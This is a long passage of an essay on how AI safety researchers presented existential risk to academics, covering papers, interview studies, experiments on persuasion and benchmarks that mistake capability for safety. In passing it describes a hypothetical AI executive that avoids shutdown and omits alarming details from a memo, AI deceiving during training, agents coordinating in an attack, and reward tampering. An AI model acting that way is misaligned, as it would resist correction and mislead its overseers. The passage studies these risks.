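Nine months later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) kept the same four research areas but put existential risk in the title and abstract. Both papers recommend anomaly detection (noticing when a system meets or does something unusual) and say it could help catch misuse and deceptive models. Only the second presents these hazards as possible contributors to an existential catastrophe, but an academic could do the same research after reading either paper.

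The paper names the danger in a very hedged way. In the abstract, it is "some" who compare building ever more powerful AI to playing with fire. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the hazards speculative, say that opinions cover the whole spectrum, and mention estimates in single-digit percentages over the next century. They then analyse the danger with ideas borrowed from safety engineering, beginning with a formula:

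Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability only to show that the three interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building away from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Work on the wider setting, such as cybersecurity, affects all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the product by society's ability to cope. If people lost control of a powerful system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would be limitless.

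They also measure reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability *p* has *k* nines, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Every extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If existential catastrophes occur randomly at a constant average rate, an extra nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average.

This gives engineers a familiar way to think about extinction, but it doesn't make the risk measurable, because nobody knows the values that would go into the formula. The risk comes out as limitless because an existential catastrophe is defined as permanent. A reader who thinks the scenario is impossible has no reason to change their mind.

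The most practical proposal in the paper is the X-Risk Sheet, a form that researchers can use to analyse how their own safety papers bear on existential risk. It would have helped some people within the field. In an online discussion of safety work at universities, one person reported spending about two hours on academics' papers and websites, and finding the research quick to summarise but the motivation hard to work out. Someone replied that it is the author's job to explain why readers should care, in a separate blog post if the paper has no room. Others preferred to judge research by its technical content, since a single project may combine an interesting ML problem, a student's own interests and several ideas about safety.

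Hendrycks and Mazeika warned against requiring researchers to show a direct link between their work and a particular disaster, because large accidents usually have many indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture or pressure to compete.

By this time, authors also had more ML research than in 2015 to cite to colleagues who distrusted blogs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses alignment in terms of deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks. It cites an introduction to alignment on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, but also a standard textbook on reinforcement learning and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a mathematical paper presented at NeurIPS in 2021.

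### Senior scientists and extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the shortest and most explicit of these texts, a single sentence. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that argues for strict limits on advanced AI, the signatories included leading AI researchers and the heads of the three main companies building such systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, had recently left Google to warn about the danger.

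The one-sentence statement gives no probability, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could still sign it. That probably helped it attract eminent signatories, but it also limits what can be inferred from their signatures. *Taking control* cites the statement and proposes that the most advanced AI development take place in a secure international facility, which a signatory could easily have opposed. Other academics objected to the emphasis on extinction itself.

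Longer papers by senior scientists used milder titles. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) addressed "extreme" risks, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Its 25 authors included Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; the psychologist Daniel Kahneman; and Russell, Krueger and Mindermann, who had each co-written one of the earlier documents.

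The 2023 statement also gave later authors something to cite. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that a loss of control could be as severe as human extinction "according to a large number of AI researchers", citing the statement and the 2023 AI Impacts survey. It separates how bad the outcome would be from how likely it is, and acknowledges that opinions on the probability vary. Authors who wanted to mention extinction in 2016 had to rely on Bostrom's book or argue the case themselves, but by 2025 they could mention it in one sentence and cite their colleagues.

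The most recent major example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), a September working paper whose 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The abstract refers to "extreme risks" and to the possibility that humanity might lose control over superhuman AI. Extinction appears once in the main text, more than halfway through, as the worst of several possible results of losing control.

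By then the reader has seen a good deal of evidence. Chan and colleagues begin with the automation of AI research itself, citing Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. They then ask whether better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. That depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new advances then grows faster than the automated workforce. One analysis of past data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

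Chan and colleagues say that these estimates are uncertain and that the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process. To show how AI might escape control, they use the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 agents coordinated on a makeshift message board. They mention extinction only after this example.

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, co-chaired the 2008–09 panel whose scepticism about an intelligence explosion Russell and colleagues quoted in 2015. In 2026 he co-wrote a paper that calls for urgent preparation for one. The panel's report may not have matched his own opinion, but the views that respected AI researchers will publicly endorse have clearly changed. Specialists have begun to cite the new paper, starting within about two months with *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), but it is too early to say how other academics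 have received it.

### What explains the change?

The restrained papers may have made academics more willing to listen to the field, which then helped the explicit ones. Some evidence supports this. The early agendas gave academics experiments to run and terms they were willing to use, and several of the same people later put their names to stronger language. But the order of events would look the same if restraint had made no difference.

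Progress in AI is the most obvious rival explanation. The extinction statement appeared about six months after ChatGPT's release, when researchers were predicting that powerful AI would arrive much sooner than they had previously thought. Chan and colleagues also attribute their sense of urgency to recent events, and as evidence they mostly cite things that AI systems could not do in 2016. Hinton and Bengio could have reached the same conclusions from watching these systems, without reading about the cleaning robot.

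The sequence also looks different once books are included, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is entirely explicit about existential risk, came out in 2014. Russell and colleagues cited it, and Amodei and colleagues used it as their example of the extreme scenarios they wanted to avoid invoking. So the papers' restraint was partly a response to explicit arguments that were already well known. The book and the papers may have worked together, with the book raising the concern and the papers giving researchers something to do about it.

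Social permission may also have mattered. A junior academic risks less by talking about extinction when someone as respected as Hinton does too. This would fit the former industry researcher's view that scientists learn which problems are theirs from what their community rewards. It would also explain how public statements could change so much by 2023 while the median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys stayed at its 2016 level.

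Finally, the documents had different readers.

| Document | Main intended readers | Wording for the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | AI researchers and scholars in related fields | Systems that "would threaten humanity" (a quotation) |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | ML researchers | "Extreme scenarios", "larger accidents" |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | AI researchers already interested in existential safety | Human extinction |
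| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | ML researchers | "Long-term and long-tail risks" |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | Safety researchers | Existential risk |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Policymakers | "Marginalization or extinction of humanity" |

In this group, the papers meant to persuade ordinary ML researchers to take up new problems don't use the word "extinction". Those that use it are written for governments or people who are already interested. So some of the apparent change over time is a change of audience. Hendrycks wrote in both styles within a year, and a large shift in academic opinion can hardly explain the difference.

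This makes the later documents a poor guide for someone about to speak to a sceptical department. A speaker can now point to Hinton's signature to show that a serious scientist can believe in the risk. But a doctoral student who opens with extinction doesn't have Hinton's reputation, and *Science* readers who accept a warning from 25 well-known authors may react differently to the same words from a stranger. Asking the signatories what changed their minds, and whether any of the earlier agendas played a part, would give better evidence, though nobody can now find out how many of them would have signed the same sentence in 2016.

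## Does raising existential risk first cost a speaker credibility?

There is fair evidence that many ML researchers dislike material centred on existential risk, but much less evidence that its position in a talk matters. One speaker has written up his conversations, and other researchers have run a series of interviews, a study in which conference authors rated introductory readings, and a small randomised experiment. Nobody in these projects presented the same talk in two different orders, and published papers reveal little about how readers would have reacted to a different opening.

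### One speaker's conversations

The advice to open with a technical problem comes largely from Hobbhahn, who had 100 to 200 conversations with academics about AI safety, ranging from short chats to invited talks. Some took place beside a poster he and a colleague showed at two European events, attended by roughly 150 and 200 ML doctoral students. Academics took him less seriously when he gave existential risk as the reason for the work, and were more likely to find the work interesting when he started from interpretability or the difficulty of controlling a system.

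Hobbhahn thought this was because people who have never considered how AI could cause extinction will probably find the idea implausible, as they can't picture the steps in between. He is similarly sceptical of claims that nuclear power plants or the overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation, mostly because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. People in AI safety also give wildly different estimates of the risk, which makes the idea harder to believe. Listeners then look for another reason why the speaker might be telling them this. Some concluded that the speaker wanted attention, and others suspected a "Pascal's mugging", an argument that uses a tiny chance of an enormous disaster to pressure people into doing something.

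Listeners may doubt a speaker's competence because they see no mechanism behind the risk, or the speaker's honesty because they suspect a bid for attention. The speaker can address the first doubt by explaining a mechanism, possibly within the first five minutes. Suspicion about motives may depend more on who the speaker is and how hard they push. Hobbhahn compared getting a hard sell to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses, and he got better feedback once he stopped trying to convert people.

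All of this is one man's impression, and he gave no counts. He also didn't choose his openings at random, so he may have used different ones with different kinds of people. Over several years he improved his pitch and became a doctoral student, which probably made academics trust him more, and AI systems became good enough for people to imagine the danger. If he opened with extinction more often in the early years, these changes would make that opening look worse than it was.

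Hobbhahn's technical openings also described serious dangers. One that worked well began with the abilities of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, and how quickly such models were improving. He then asked people to imagine a similar system ten years later that nobody understood or could control. Another pitch was that ML systems will have an incentive to deceive once they are powerful enough to know that they are in training. Even his poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes. Since the academics who responded well had often heard from him that AI could go badly wrong, his experience is evidence against opening with extinction, but not against opening with the dangers of AI more generally.

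Some academics may not mind hearing about extinction first. One commenter, who teaches psychology students, had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years. He agreed with almost everything Hobbhahn reported, but found that the best framing depended on the listener's politics. Left-leaning academics often responded more to algorithmic bias and unemployment, while conservative ones were often quite receptive to existential risk because they tended to see civilisation as fragile. This is another impression without counts, based mostly on conversations outside computer science.

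### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, presented the arguments for long-term risk to 97 AI researchers in interviews. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked only in universities, and doctoral students were the largest group. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (2023) that the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

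Gates led up to the risk gradually. Gates first asked each person about their own research, then about what excited and worried them about AI, and then about the world in fifty years. Gates next described AI's progress since 2012 and asked whether people would ever build very general systems that could replace a scientist or a chief executive.

Gates then presented the arguments for danger, using the example of an imaginary AI chief executive. Its owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. But nobody knows how to translate human values fully into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so the system may do something its owners did not want. Gates asked what people thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Next in the story, the AI notices that its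 plans fail whenever somebody shuts it down. It needs human approval for a one-page memo, so it leaves out whatever might cause alarm. Gates then asked about the claim that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down, and that this is dangerous.

| Argument | People who answered | Accepted it at some point | Never accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous | 95 | 55 (58%) | 40 (42%) |
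| Systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown, which is dangerous | 91 | 55 (60%) | 36 (40%) |

These figures favor the arguments because they count people as accepting a claim if they called it valid at any point, even if they also called it invalid. At some point in the conversation, 58 people rejected the first argument, so at least 18 of the 95 both accepted and rejected it. Among academics who answered both questions, 44% accepted both arguments. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

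Most of the objections were about engineering. Some researchers expected developers to solve alignment as a normal part of building AI, or to catch faults by testing systems before release. Others pointed out that people are imperfectly aligned with one another too, which they thought limited how bad the problem could be. The most common replies about shutdown were that designers would not write an objective that gave an AI an incentive to avoid it, and that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen people considered misuse a bigger problem, and 11 thought AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

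Researchers who raise these objections have listened to the argument and disagree with it. A speaker who sees a listener lose interest when extinction comes up may conclude that the topic has hurt the speaker's credibility, when the listener just thinks that testing will catch the problem. In that case, moving the argument to the end of the talk would only delay the disagreement.

Many interviewees also hadn't accepted that AGI would be built. Three quarters said at some point that humanity would eventually build it, and Gates concluded that believing this was roughly a prerequisite for concern about the risk. Of the 30 people who said at some point that it would never happen, nine also estimated in the same interview when it might. A speaker who opens with extinction asks such listeners to accept AGI, misaligned goals and a loss of control all at once. Gates raised each step separately and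 let people answer before going on.

There is little sign that these conversations made researchers think less of the interviewer. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The question about beliefs was yes-or-no, so a researcher who had become more sceptical could also have said yes. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed, and AI was in the news at the time, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. But a 95% reply rate would be surprising if academics routinely dismissed anyone who raised long-term danger.

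Gates had advantages that most speakers lack. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), which released 11 of the interviews, Gates mentioned a noticeably friendly manner, a decent knowledge of AI, and connections to Stanford and Berkeley. Gates compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, regardless of how good the arguments are. Those 11 researchers were also paid. Gates didn't start with the risk, even though a private hour with a friendly insider is a much easier setting than a lecture hall.

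The interviews also give some evidence against the idea that the most successful academics are the hardest to reach. Gates found that researchers who accepted the arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure based on how many well-cited papers a person has written. They also tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people. Those who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger, which doesn't fit Hobbhahn's impression of professors. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for how many there were, so some of these results are probably flukes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, seemed more sympathetic than those in computer vision, but Gates warned readers not to trust most of the comparisons between subfields.

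### Eight introductions

Gates then worked with Collin Burns on a pilot study of written and recorded introductions to AI safety, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). The roughly 28 participants were drawn at random from authors at three leading ML conferences. They read or watched eight introductions and rated each on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative.

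| Overall place | Introduction | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, first posts of *More Is Different for AI* | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, talk on what researchers think about AI risk | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, essay urging language researchers to engage with AI safety | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, common arguments about alignment | 7 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, overview of alignment research | 5 |
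| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, why alignment could be hard with deep learning | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 3 |

The rankings are approximate, and Gates and Burns treated second and third place as roughly tied, as well as fourth and fifth. But the lowest rankings look bad for the risk-first approach. Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces, which a commenter picked out as perhaps the most direct about existential risk, came last. In written answers, participants repeatedly complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or on fears. They wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. Gates and Burns themselves admired the three lowest-ranked pieces, but they concluded that material popular in effective altruism, a movement that many people in AI safety came from, may not work well for ML researchers.

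The second most popular introduction, Gates's talk, is harder to explain. It argued openly for existential risk, but it worked up to the subject and showed the audience what their colleagues thought of it. The first 23 minutes cover recent progress in AI, when researchers expect AGI, and the case for existential risk. The next 25 minutes describe the interviews, including the objections. Participants may have been kind to the talk because Gates was running the study and hadn't yet paid them. Gates doubted this, since they had been happy to criticise the talk in writing.

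Steinhardt's first place is weaker evidence for technical openings than it looks. The posts that participants read make no explicit claim about existential risk and hardly mention alignment. One commenter said an article on a completely different subject could have won. Gates and Burns asked participants how much they liked and agreed with each piece and how informative they found it, but not whether it had changed their minds. Another reader guessed that a typical ML researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a research field and why some people fear a catastrophe. Gates agreed that the pieces differed in content as well as presentation, and had no data on what researchers thought after reading them.

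Everyone also went through the material in the same order. The three least popular introductions were in the third, fourth and fifth of seven sessions, which took three and a half hours in total. Carlsmith's talk came right after the posts participants liked best, so it may have suffered by comparison. Participants may also have been getting tired, then cheered up for Gates's talk because it was about people like themselves. Shuffling the order for each participant would have controlled for these effects.

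The participants could also see who had written each piece. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell were all established AI researchers, while Carlsmith is a philosopher and Cotra worked for a grant-making organisation. A reader may call an idea thought-provoking if it comes from a respected colleague but speculative if it comes from a stranger. One commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates thought status was important but doubted they would have the money, or enough access to researchers, to test it. Status can't explain the whole ranking, because Gates came second and was not an AI researcher.

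The pieces also differed in style and length. Cotra's essay explains misalignment partly through an analogy with a child who must hire adults to run a company, a style closer to philosophy than to an ML paper. Participants who rated Carlsmith's talk low may have disliked the subject of extinction, the philosophical style, or having to do a third half-hour of homework.

The small sample adds further uncertainty. Gates and Burns published averages without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. A commenter tried this for the two most popular pieces, using the question about how much people liked them. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, each from 29 ratings and with a standard error of 0.2. (The standard error measures how far an average is likely to stray from its true value by chance.) The commenter divided the difference by its standard error:

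t = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3 / 0.283 ≈ 1.06

If researchers in general liked the two pieces equally, a study of this size would produce a gap at least this large about 29% of the time (p ≈ 0.29).

The calculation is correct for two separate groups of 29 people, but the same people rated both pieces. Some people give high marks to everything and others are hard to please. Those habits make each average less certain, but they cancel out when one person's rating for Gates is subtracted from the same person's rating for Steinhardt. The proper standard error therefore depends on *r*, the correlation between the two sets of ratings:

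Standard error of the difference = √(0.2² + 0.2² − 2 × *r* × 0.2 × 0.2)

If *r* is 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.2, *t* rises to 1.5 and the p-value is about 0.14. If *r* is 0.8, the p-value is about 0.03, which most researchers would call significant. The averages alone aren't enough to calculate *r*, but Gates and Burns put the individual ratings online, so anyone could calculate it.

The gap between either of these pieces and Carlsmith's matters more to a speaker deciding how to open a talk. It is also larger and less likely to be due to chance. Still, anyone who tests all 28 pairs of the eight introductions at the usual 5% threshold should expect one or two to look significant even if researchers liked every introduction equally.

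### A randomised experiment

Field's survey of 111 AI experts' beliefs also included an experiment. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Participants rated the same nine statements about AI before and after reading.

One reading was an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which Gates and Burns had also used. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a dramatic near future. The third was Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that Field says focuses on other technologies. The control was a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. The article avoided AGI and existential risk.

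After the readings, participants were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more likely to think that researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. When participants rated how plausible and convincing their text was, Russell's scored highest. Field took this as a sign that warnings from experts are better received than alarmist scenarios, but acknowledged that the differences in reactions were not statistically significant. Russell's essay had ranked only fifth of eight in the earlier pilot, so it may have benefited from being compared with weaker texts.

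None of the four participants' objections that Field printed mentions extinction. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others objected to forecasts that simply extend a trend line, which suggests that they had read Aschenbrenner. These readers disliked the method of argument, and a speaker could make the same mistake in a talk about jobs.

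It would be wrong to conclude from the result that the opening makes no difference. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were even. Suppose that Russell's text really did reduce the belief that risks are overstated by half a standard deviation more than the control article did, an effect that researchers conventionally call medium. Answers to that statement had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the effect would be about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 22 is:

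1.19 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.36 points

The difference would have to be about twice that, or roughly 0.7 points, to count as significant. The experiment would therefore have a little over a one in three chance of detecting a real effect of 0.6 points, and would need about 64 people per text to raise that chance to 80%.

Asking people the same questions before and after the reading helps, for the same reason that paired ratings would have helped in the pilot. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, the chance of detecting a moderate effect would rise to roughly 70%, but the chance of detecting a small one would be much lower. A text about extinction could also have made readers noticeably less concerned without Field detecting it.

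The results may also make the readings look better received than they were, because 24 people didn't finish. Some may have run out of time, but others may have given up because the text annoyed them. Comparing how many people abandoned each text would itself be useful, since willingness to keep listening is part of credibility.

All the participants had just rated statements about catastrophic risk, so none came to the subject unprepared. Academics who come to a seminar on interpretability and hear about extinction in the first minute may react quite differently. The four texts also had different authors, arguments and styles, so even with many more participants, Field could not have attributed a difference between them to the mention of extinction.

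### Experiments on the general public

Studies of the general public are a poor substitute, because they mostly measure something other than a speaker's credibility. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Respondents repeatedly chose the most and least compelling of four messages, drawn from a set of 18 on six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues use the result to argue for campaigning on everyday concerns. But people can believe a warning about extinction and still be more willing to sign a petition about their children. And because the format forces a ranking, one theme would have come last even if all six had been persuasive.

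A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, was more encouraging. He asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79% said it made them more concerned. The texts' effects did not differ significantly. Wilson had no control text, 20 participants were his friends and relatives, and people who have just read a warning may say they are worried because they think they are expected to.

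Academics may react differently from either group. They know more about the technology, they judge the speaker as a possible colleague, and they could lose some standing by agreeing too readily. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the public's response partly to the lack of any personal connection with runaway AI, an explanation that fits poorly for people who build AI systems. Their other explanations include a reluctance to think about death, which professors presumably share, and a tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which education does not reliably correct.

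### How to isolate the effect

A better experiment would keep the speaker and the content the same and change only the order. One person could record a twenty-minute talk in separate parts, including a technical demonstration and the argument for existential risk. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would see the demonstration first, and the other half would see the argument for existential risk first. Apart from the order, only the linking sentences would differ. The invitation would describe the talk only as a talk about AI research, so that people who find the idea of human extinction from AI silly would not stay away.

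Participants would rate the speaker's competence and honesty after five minutes and again at the end. A difference that appeared early and then vanished would mean that listeners forgive an alarming start. The researchers would also record when people stopped watching, and ask everyone what the speaker thought AI safety was for. The analysis would have to include people who leave early, because some of those who see the technical version will leave before hearing about extinction and may think well of the speaker for that reason.

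The experiment would need more people than Gates and Burns or Field had. With 64 viewers of each version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. To have the same chance of detecting a fifth of a standard deviation, it would need about 390 viewers per version, or nearly 800 researchers in total. At a response rate of 10%, that means about 8,000 invitations. AI Impacts emailed more than twice as many addresses for its latest survey, so this is expensive but possible. With a larger budget, the researchers could also record a famous professor giving both versions of the talk, to find out whether an eminent speaker can open with extinction without losing credibility.

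A presenter at a poster session could run a rougher version with little extra effort. The presenter would toss a coin before each conversation to choose the opening, and a colleague standing out of earshot would note whether the visitor was still there five minutes later. If 70% of visitors stayed after the technical opening and 50% after the extinction opening, two hundred conversations, about as many as Hobbhahn had, would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

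## What do academics misunderstand when existential risk is left out?

An academic can enjoy a talk on AI safety and think well of the speaker, yet misunderstand what the speaker worries about. The case against leaving out existential risk depends on this misunderstanding lasting long enough to affect which problems the academic works on, or how they judge other people's work.

### Filling in a familiar meaning

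When a speaker doesn't explain what AI safety research is trying to prevent, listeners assume it is about something they already know. Some academics thought Hobbhahn was talking about fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. He granted that all three belong to a very wide definition of AI safety, but he cared about alignment.

Most academics Hobbhahn met also thought that deliberate abuse of AI, for example to build a surveillance state, was a much bigger problem than unintended effects. They had a strong intuition that AI is just a tool and will do what we want. Hobbhahn listed abuse among the dangers a speaker could discuss instead of existential risk, but a talk focused on abuse gives listeners no reason to question that intuition.

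A listener who looked up the academic literature would find support for the familiar meanings. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data. The smallest, on "undesirable behaviour", covered systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and included some papers directly about existential risk.

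The search method explains part of this contrast. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in many papers on noisy data, although they dropped those that gave no safety motive. They excluded forum posts and most preprints, where much of the writing on existential risk appears, and stopped searching in November 2023. They also put papers about AI systems whose goals conflict with people's preferences in a different category. Still, the review is a fair guide to what an academic would have found in a library database.

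More recent definitions are mostly broad. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025), an engineering paper, defines AI safety as ensuring that systems "function as intended" while preventing harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, adopts that wording. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for all work on preventing or reducing harm from AI. Loss of control fits under each of these definitions, but a reader couldn't tell from them that it is many safety researchers' main concern.

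It is harder to say whether the meaning of "AI safety" has drifted. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* suggests that the severity of the worst risks helped make the term prominent, and that influential documents such as the International AI Safety Report now use it for the full range of risks from advanced AI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead describe recent discussion as narrowing the term to existential risk. The two accounts may draw on different sources. A professor who learned the term from newspapers in 2023 and one who learned it from an engineering journal in 2025 could interpret the same talk quite differently.

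Asking the speaker for a definition may not help either. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), many safety researchers would probably agree that the field covers all harm from AI, but in practice they often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. A speaker could therefore sincerely give the broad definition and leave the listener as confused as before. Specialists in safety-critical systems may mean something else by "safety". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to equating safety with a system doing what its designers intended, because a system can meet well-intentioned specifications and still cause harm. An engineer who thinks this way would not think a talk about alignment had addressed safety.

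### New labels for existing work

Hobbhahn tried to show academics how they could move from their own research to safety research. For example, he would suggest that someone in reinforcement learning study how to design better rewards. But people were often more interested in making their current topic sound like AI safety than in changing it much. He found this understandable, since a doctoral student who changes topic may lose a publication, while adding a sentence to the introduction carries no such risk. He admitted to having relabeled his own work this way, and advised readers to point out the practice politely whenever they saw it.

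That advice only works if the speaker and the listener agree on what counts as safety research. If the listener has only heard that AI should be reliable, a slightly more accurate medical classifier counts, and the speaker has nothing to point out. Leaving out existential risk therefore makes relabelling easier, but it can't be the only cause. Many of Hobbhahn's conversations did cover existential risk, and the label is useful to a researcher whatever the speaker said.

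*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) discusses several reasons why someone might present ordinary AI research as safety research. Grant applicants want to appeal to funders, and companies want to look responsible. Other researchers may accept a paper as safety research just because a well-known safety team wrote it. Ren and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks can distinguish a safer model from one that is just more capable, but they did not measure how often ordinary research passes as safety research for these reasons.

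### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, and put the results in a matrix *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If PC₁ is that set of weights, each model *i* gets a single score:

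Capabilities scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on general capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

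| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
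| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. A company could train a bigger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce this as progress on safety.

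These results show that the label "safety" is an unreliable guide to what a project will achieve, but they don't show that leaving out existential risk is the cause. Ren and colleagues noted that scalable oversight, the area QuALITY belongs to, was popular with researchers from the effective altruism movement at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but had attracted little interest from other AI researchers. Many of the researchers it attracted must have known the existential argument, and they still used benchmarks that mostly track capability. The main bias benchmarks, which matter to many academics for different reasons, tracked capability less. Ren and colleagues blamed the habit of deriving research topics from distant risks, and wanted researchers to measure correlations with capability instead.

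Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the study, questioned the method. One pointed out that newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training, so capability and safety scores may correlate because both rose over time. The same reader thought that choosing different models could lower a correlation. A member of the team agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models and tests, but defended them as a starting point for asking which problems will remain as models improve. Truthfulness can still be important when TruthfulQA scores correlate highly with capability, but the correlation suggests that companies will improve those scores anyway, so an academic's effort adds less.

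Later studies support the general finding and add to the doubts about individual figures. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records. It was only 0.16 when the score counted just the safe records that a model recognised as safe. This second correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models they tested, which shows that a correlation from a handful of models can mislead.

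*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It found that scores on some safety benchmarks track capability, and that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models differently. One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the man may be biased, but it may also just be bad at reasoning. The models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias tests. According to the paper, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

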